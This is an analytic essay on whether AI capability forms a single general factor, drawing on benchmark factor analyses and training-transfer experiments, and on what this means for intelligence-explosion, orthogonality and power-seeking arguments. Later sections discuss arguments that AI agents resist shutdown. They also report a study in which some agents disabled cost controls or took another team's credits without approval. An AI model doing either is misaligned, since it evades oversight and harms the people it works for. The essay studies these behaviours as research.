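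The method doesn't produce this result automatically. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, and finds that one factor explains only 47% of the variance and that three factors fit the data best. Scores on one benchmark tend to fall as scores on the others in its group rise, because it gives higher scores to models that are less ready to refuse.

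Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the dominant factor in ordinary benchmarks, and the scores would look much the same under either. On the "deep" reading, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores everywhere. On the "contingent" reading, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but they rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work.

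Epoch AI's data slightly support the contingent reading. They come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first component accounts for about half the variance in the benchmark scores. A smaller component, of borderline statistical significance, gives high weights to operating a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the Claude models in the data had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence, and one company's priorities over a year or two can't settle much.

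Model size also explains part of the correlation between scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor on one public leaderboard is largely a stand-in for model size. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises a later analysis in which Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is a common cause of a sort, since bigger models tend to be better at many things, but this doesn't show that those abilities are one faculty. Good nutrition can likewise improve a child's memory, attention and eyesight, which are separate faculties.

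### Did the factor shrink?

Krakauer asked whether the dominant factor has changed over time. He divided models by release date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
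| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that models' abilities stopped improving together as developers began to specialise. But the 64% figure comes from four models on four benchmarks, where the first component's share can't be lower than 25%, and he acknowledges that the standard significance test can't be used on a sample this small. With a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the middle two periods, but each period had only seven models, so this could be chance. The newest models also scored close to full marks on some of the older benchmarks, and when scores bunch together at the top, correlations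 can fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

Other problems make the factor look larger than it is. Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the models span enough years. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which may give them similar strengths without a shared mechanism. And developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, whereas people rarely train for IQ tests.

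Krakauer also finds that once he removes the first component, the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but most of the negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the component. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in it, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a surplus on one benchmark means a deficit elsewhere. With five benchmarks and similar amounts of leftover variation, the average correlation has to be near −0.25. The pairs that still correlate positively are more informative than this average. They are competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

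Zhu's newer and larger analysis makes a collapse look unlikely. It uses a July 2026 leaderboard and covers 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. The first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance, and the usual tests support keeping only one factor. About half of the variation in the leading factor is associated with release date.

Even so, one number loses useful information. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. Three factors did slightly better than one with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with tree-based methods. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026), which used 65 models and 163 tasks, also found that several abilities predict results on unseen tasks better than one does. Its main analysis leaves out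 reasoning models. A large general factor can exist alongside narrower ones, as most psychologists think it does in people.

### People on the same scale, and the missing unit

People and AI models can be placed on one scale of capability only if they find roughly the same things difficult, and often they don't. Most people get nearly full marks on the abstract visual puzzles of a benchmark called ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have done the reverse, so no single ordering of the two benchmarks by difficulty fits both groups.

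Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch within single tasks. In one task, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. People mostly struggle to remember their earlier moves, and a written record brings them close to a perfect score. The models had the full record from the start, but several scored near zero on the hard version with images. Across all the tasks, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched people's pattern of difficulty about as closely as people matched one another's. The human sample was only eleven people, but the match for the other eight models was close to zero or negative.

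Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that even if the orderings agreed, capability would still lack an interval scale like temperature's, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter. The step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists define the scale that way.

Epoch AI's index has the same weakness. Epoch calls the scale arbitrary and sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Changing the zero or the size of the units would be harmless, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but Lewis objects that the relative sizes of the gaps are also a matter of choice. Epoch assumes that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. On the basic curve, a model that scores 50% is one unit more capable than a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores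 88% is three units more capable than the model at 27%. A differently shaped curve fits the data about equally well and would space the models differently.

Lewis shows how much the choice of scale matters using time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to those minutes, the update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it is a much more ordinary step, and we can't determine from the data which scale is right.

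Lewis also worries that people design benchmarks to separate the models that are current at the time. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time of the first reasoning models, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from the tests. He admits the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

His argument leaves "twice as capable" without a clear meaning, but it mostly doesn't affect rankings. Epoch AI's median of 0.73 is a correlation between ranks, which requires no units, and a model that beats another on every task is still better at those tasks.

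### Training one skill and testing the others

Unlike people, AI models can be copied, so a researcher can train one copy on a single skill and compare it with the original. Training on mathematics should improve performance on unrelated tasks if a single ability underlies performance on all tasks, but not if the abilities are separate. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

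In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence against a simple version of the deep reading. They trained two open models, a Qwen and a Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. If the training had simply raised a general ability, both should have improved on those tasks too.

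Cheng and colleagues think that this kind of training changes which strategies a model prefers. They found that the average number of different strategies in the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions fell from 3.24 per question before training to 2.66 after. The model's score on another task can rise if a favoured strategy suits that task, or fall if the task needs a strategy that training has made rarer. This explanation is closer to Thomson's account than to Spearman's, because tasks improve together only to the extent that they use the same strategies.

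Other results are consistent with this. In *CARE-RL* (2026), mathematics training raised a small model's average mathematics score from 53.5 to 61.7 but lowered its chat and instruction-following scores by about one point each. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compares six negotiation and social tasks. Training on one price-negotiation task raised the score on another from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on the second task also helped with the first, but it had almost no average effect across all five other tasks.

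Some of the transfer is wider. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer's command line would respond to an action. The model also improved by 5 to 12 points at predicting the responses of search tools, software projects and other programs, which use quite different formats. All of these tasks were still prediction, so they had a lot in common. In *GlyphBench* (2026), training on a mixture of 100 games helped with separate reasoning problems more than training on mathematics or code did. The comparison used only 100 mathematics problems and 100 coding problems, so the variety of the games may have mattered more than the fact that they were games.

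These results count against the idea of a single ability that any training will raise, and against the idea that skills are completely separate. But the experiments used fairly small models and short periods of specialised training. The best evidence for the deep reading comes from the much broader training that models receive before they specialise. Epoch AI points out that early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, and they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

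## What arguments about AI risk need from these concepts

If intelligence is not a single capacity, some well-known arguments about the dangers of AI may fail, because they seem to compare machines with people on one scale. The most famous is the argument for an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and people would soon be far behind. Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

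### Smarter than humans at what?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that there is no single scale of intelligence. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions, so it is meaningless to call a machine "smarter than humans". A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly compares the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with people above the other animals.

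This objection doesn't defeat Good's definition, because the definition doesn't need a single scale. A machine that is better than everyone at every intellectual activity ranks above people however the activities are weighted. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, works in nearly the same way, although "greatly" has to be defined for each domain (in a game, it might mean that the best human players almost never win). The squirrel isn't superintelligent on either definition, since it beats people at one task and does worse than them at thousands.

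Kelly also predicts that no single system will ever be better than people at everything they do. This forecast about engineering could be right or wrong whatever intelligence turns out to be. His main reason is that a general system can't outperform specialised ones, but early language models outperformed specialised systems on many tasks.

Dominance defines where an intelligence explosion would end, but it doesn't explain how machines would get there. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt that part of the argument without using the concept of intelligence. His version requires a capacity G that helps a system build systems with more of G, and a capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science or to take over the world. His example of G is programming ability, since a machine that programs better than any person might write a program that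 is even better at programming.

Let $G(x)$ be the amount of this capacity that system $x$ has, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest amount in any system that $x$ could build. Chalmers assumes that people can build a system with more G than they have. He also assumes that when one system has more G than another, its $G'$ is greater by at least the same ratio. If the first machine has $\delta$ times as much G as its human builders, it can then build a machine with at least $\delta$ times as much as itself, and so on. After $n$ generations,

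$$G_n \geq \delta^n G_0$$

where $G_0$ is the human level. With gains of 10% per generation, G would be a hundred times the human level after 49 generations.

The assumption about ratios most needs evidence. If the gains were 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and kept halving, G would level off about 21% above the human level and there would be no explosion. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this sort. He replies that even among people, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design, and contrasts Alan Turing with an average person. One famous case is weak evidence, though. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions lack support and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism.

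Ratios also require a scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. The problem is again that intelligence has no agreed unit, but it is milder for a specific capacity such as programming, where we can at least compare how many hours two systems take to write the same program.

An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if no other ability came with it. The other abilities should rise too on the deep reading of AI test scores, but they might not on the contingent reading. Even then, Chalmers points out that G only has to go with the ability to *build* systems that have H. A machine that was very bad at biology but excellent at programming might write a separate program that was good at biology. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that creates a greater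 mind, which can create "a yet greater mind", but Kelly would object that thinking can't replace experiments. This is a fair point about speed, because a computer can test a new program at once but a drug trial takes years. So the argument might succeed for some capacities and fail for others.

Finally, the machines would have to use their abilities. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might decide not to build successors. That uncertainty has nothing to do with whether intelligence is one thing.

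### Two meanings of "intelligence"

An intelligence explosion might do no harm if the resulting machines had good goals. The usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction, therefore adds a premise about goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises. The singularity premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality premise is Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are true, an uncontrollable machine might have goals that lead to human extinction.

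Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity premise it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the orthogonality premise it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals a system has. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between premises is invalid. Someone would make the same mistake by arguing that jade is rich in sodium, which is true of jadeite, and that a nephrite bracelet is jade, so the bracelet is rich in sodium.

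One possible repair is to use general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality premise then looks false. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a person brought up to care only about making paperclips could come to see that goal as a mistake. A machine that thinks far better than people should be able to do the same. Defenders of the premise would have to show that such a machine couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revision.

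The fact that people sometimes revise their goals doesn't show that all clever agents end up with good ones. The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it allows for a machine that thinks about its goals for a long time and keeps them.

The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, already has superhuman instrumental intelligence within the game, but it is harmless because it considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would have to think beyond the game and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could think about bribery but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

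The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But it would judge "bad" by its own goal, and if it won as many games either way, it would conclude that the killing was not bad by that standard. Häggström compares this to considering the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which an intelligent agent can understand but its intelligence stops it from believing.

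The same reasoning explains why, on Häggström's view, a machine would rarely change its final goal. Suppose a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It would switch only in strange cases, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker takes up ecosystem protection, and promises $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. Switching would then lead to more paperclips than keeping the original goal.

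Müller and Cannon charge the argument for AI risk with equivocating on "intelligence". They take general intelligence to include both the ability to cope with many kinds of situation and the ability to judge whether one's goals are worth having. The singularity premise requires only the first, which answers the charge. People have both abilities, but to expect machines with the first to have the second, we would have to assume that general intelligence is a kind whose properties some mechanism holds together. So the critics of the risk argument make a stronger assumption about kinds than its defenders do. Häggström treats intelligence as multidimensional, and says that an agent becomes more intelligent when it improves on at least one dimension and gets worse on none.

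Häggström's reply assumes a machine with a stable final goal, and he admits that this makes part of his defence slightly circular. A system that weighs several goals against one another, as people do, could revise some in light of the others. He suggests that this human flexibility may be a symptom of confusion, but he doesn't show that an intelligent machine would be free of it.

Häggström also leaves room for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. Moral realism would protect people only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could also discover the moral truth, and knowing it would make the agent act on it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Someone who gave it a 50% chance should at most halve the probability of catastrophe that the argument supports. Even if it were true, people might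 not be safe. If the objectively best outcome were the greatest possible pleasure, a possibility Häggström takes from Bostrom, a machine might turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

### From "agent" to "it will resist shutdown"

Häggström also relies on the instrumental convergence thesis. Whatever a system's final goal is, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running and has more resources, so sufficiently intelligent agents are likely to seek both. Knowing only that a system is an agent would let us predict that it will gather resources and resist shutdown only if agency supports induction as chlorine does, so that what we learn from some agents carries over to others. A thermostat arguably has a little agency on Dung's account, but it doesn't resist being unplugged.

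SJ Beard, a researcher on existential risk, criticises this way of thinking in *Agency is not a natural kind*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Beard argues that a natural kind has either a clear boundary or a clear property that all its members have to some extent, and that agency has neither. In Beard's view, human behaviour comes from a messy mix of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and AI models that learned to simulate people are just as messy. Calling something an agent summarises how it makes decisions, and a summary that works well for people may mislead us about AI. Beard compares this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is a convenient description of other facts, and that this description can fail in unusual cases.

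Beard mainly worries that people who treat agency as a kind go on to treat every real agent as an imperfect version of an ideal one. The ideal agent maximises utility, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. The usual argument for this ideal is that any other agent could lose out through a series of trades that each seem acceptable. For example, someone might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, but be unable to rank either against being a lawyer. They could swap good writing for law, then law for bad writing, and end up worse off. Beard replies that the person can avoid this loss, without ranking writing against law, just by refusing any swap for something that isn't strictly better. So the argument doesn't show that capable agents need a single score for everything.

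Several commenters disagreed. One asked which notion of a natural kind Beard had in mind, since on a view like Quine's, agency qualifies no less than many other biological concepts. This commenter also thought that utility maximisation belonged to the theory of rationality and that many accounts of agency do without it. Another argued that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept, especially for organisms that can move, sense and handle things, even though real agents are loose bundles of heuristics. A third argued that companies will want goal-directed systems, for instance to run businesses, and that safety researchers have to plan for that. Beard accepted some of this, said that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, and doubted that natural kinds had been the most helpful way to present the argument.

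The commenters may well be right that agency is a kind on a looser account such as Boyd's, at least among animals. But the short inference would still fail, because evolution favoured animals that protected themselves, while developers select AI models for other things. The full argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on animals, since it applies to any system that can foresee a shutdown, recognise that the shutdown would interfere with its goal, and plan around it. Beard doesn't claim that a different view of agency would make AI safety easy.

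In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith lists the specific properties his argument uses, so the argument doesn't require agency to be a natural kind. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as science, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent fairly accurately what would happen if it gained and kept power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. A chess program plans in a narrow sense but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

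This list is more useful than the word "agent" because evaluators can look for each property separately, and Carlsmith allows strategic awareness to come in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also distinguishes kinds and levels of agency before it considers the risks of agential AI. But a system that knows what it could gain from power may not try to get it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, treats the claim that some capable systems with the wrong goals will seek power as a separate one. Supporting that claim requires evidence about what systems do.

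Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, collected some. They gave ten AI models seven computing tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cost-control system was about to stop the training of a machine-learning model. The AI could save the work and request an extension, or disable the cost controls. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval. Each task had eight versions, which differed in ways such as the stakes, whether anyone was watching and whether the official procedure worked. Two of the versions permitted the shortcut. Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

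The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. They took it in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure couldn't work, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

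All ten models ran as agents in the same simple program. If being an agent were enough to make a system grab resources or protect itself, this behaviour should have been common in all of them. The model and the situation made much more difference. The behaviour became more common when there was no other way to finish the task, as we would expect if the models were reasoning instrumentally, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the behaviour alone doesn't reveal its cause. The tasks were also short and the stakes low, so the low overall rate is weak evidence about systems that can plan over months.

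### Can a pluralist expect a catastrophe?

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that people's views of intelligence shape what they fear from AI. In their account, realists worry mainly about a superintelligence that pursues its goals in every domain, and they look for universal principles for keeping any system safe. Pluralists worry about many separate harms, such as biased software in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and want a remedy for each. Realists also tend to favour rules based on how capable a system is, while pluralists tend to favour rules based on how people use it, as in the EU's AI Act.

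This may be a fair description of the two camps, and Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers have both worries. But neither worry follows from a view about intelligence. A realist might believe in a single scale of intelligence and still expect machines to stop improving a little above the human level. Realism also doesn't imply that an intelligent system will pursue goals of its own, which is a question about agency.

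A pluralist can consistently expect a catastrophe from a system with uneven abilities. Carlsmith requires only that the system outperform the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring power. It might be excellent at breaking into computers and persuading people but fail at visual puzzles that most people find easy. Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument, also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly. Pluralism also makes it less reassuring when a system fails an easy test. The failure would probably indicate weakness in other areas if intelligence were a single capacity, but if abilities are separate, it is little evidence about whether the system could attack a power grid.

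Uneven abilities offer some protection. Suppose a plan has five steps, each needing a different ability, and fails if any step fails. A system with a 95% chance of success at four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth will complete the plan about 8% of the time. A more even system, with a 70% chance at each step, will complete it about 17% of the time, even though its average chance per step is lower. But the uneven system might pay a person or use another program to do its weak step. If that helper also succeeds 95% of the time, the plan will succeed about 77% of the time.

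The strictest pluralists deny that anyone can meaningfully compare people and machines, perhaps even at a single task. They would have to reject Carlsmith's comparison with the best humans, but they could still expect a catastrophe from AI, since a virus can cause a pandemic without being intelligent on any scale.
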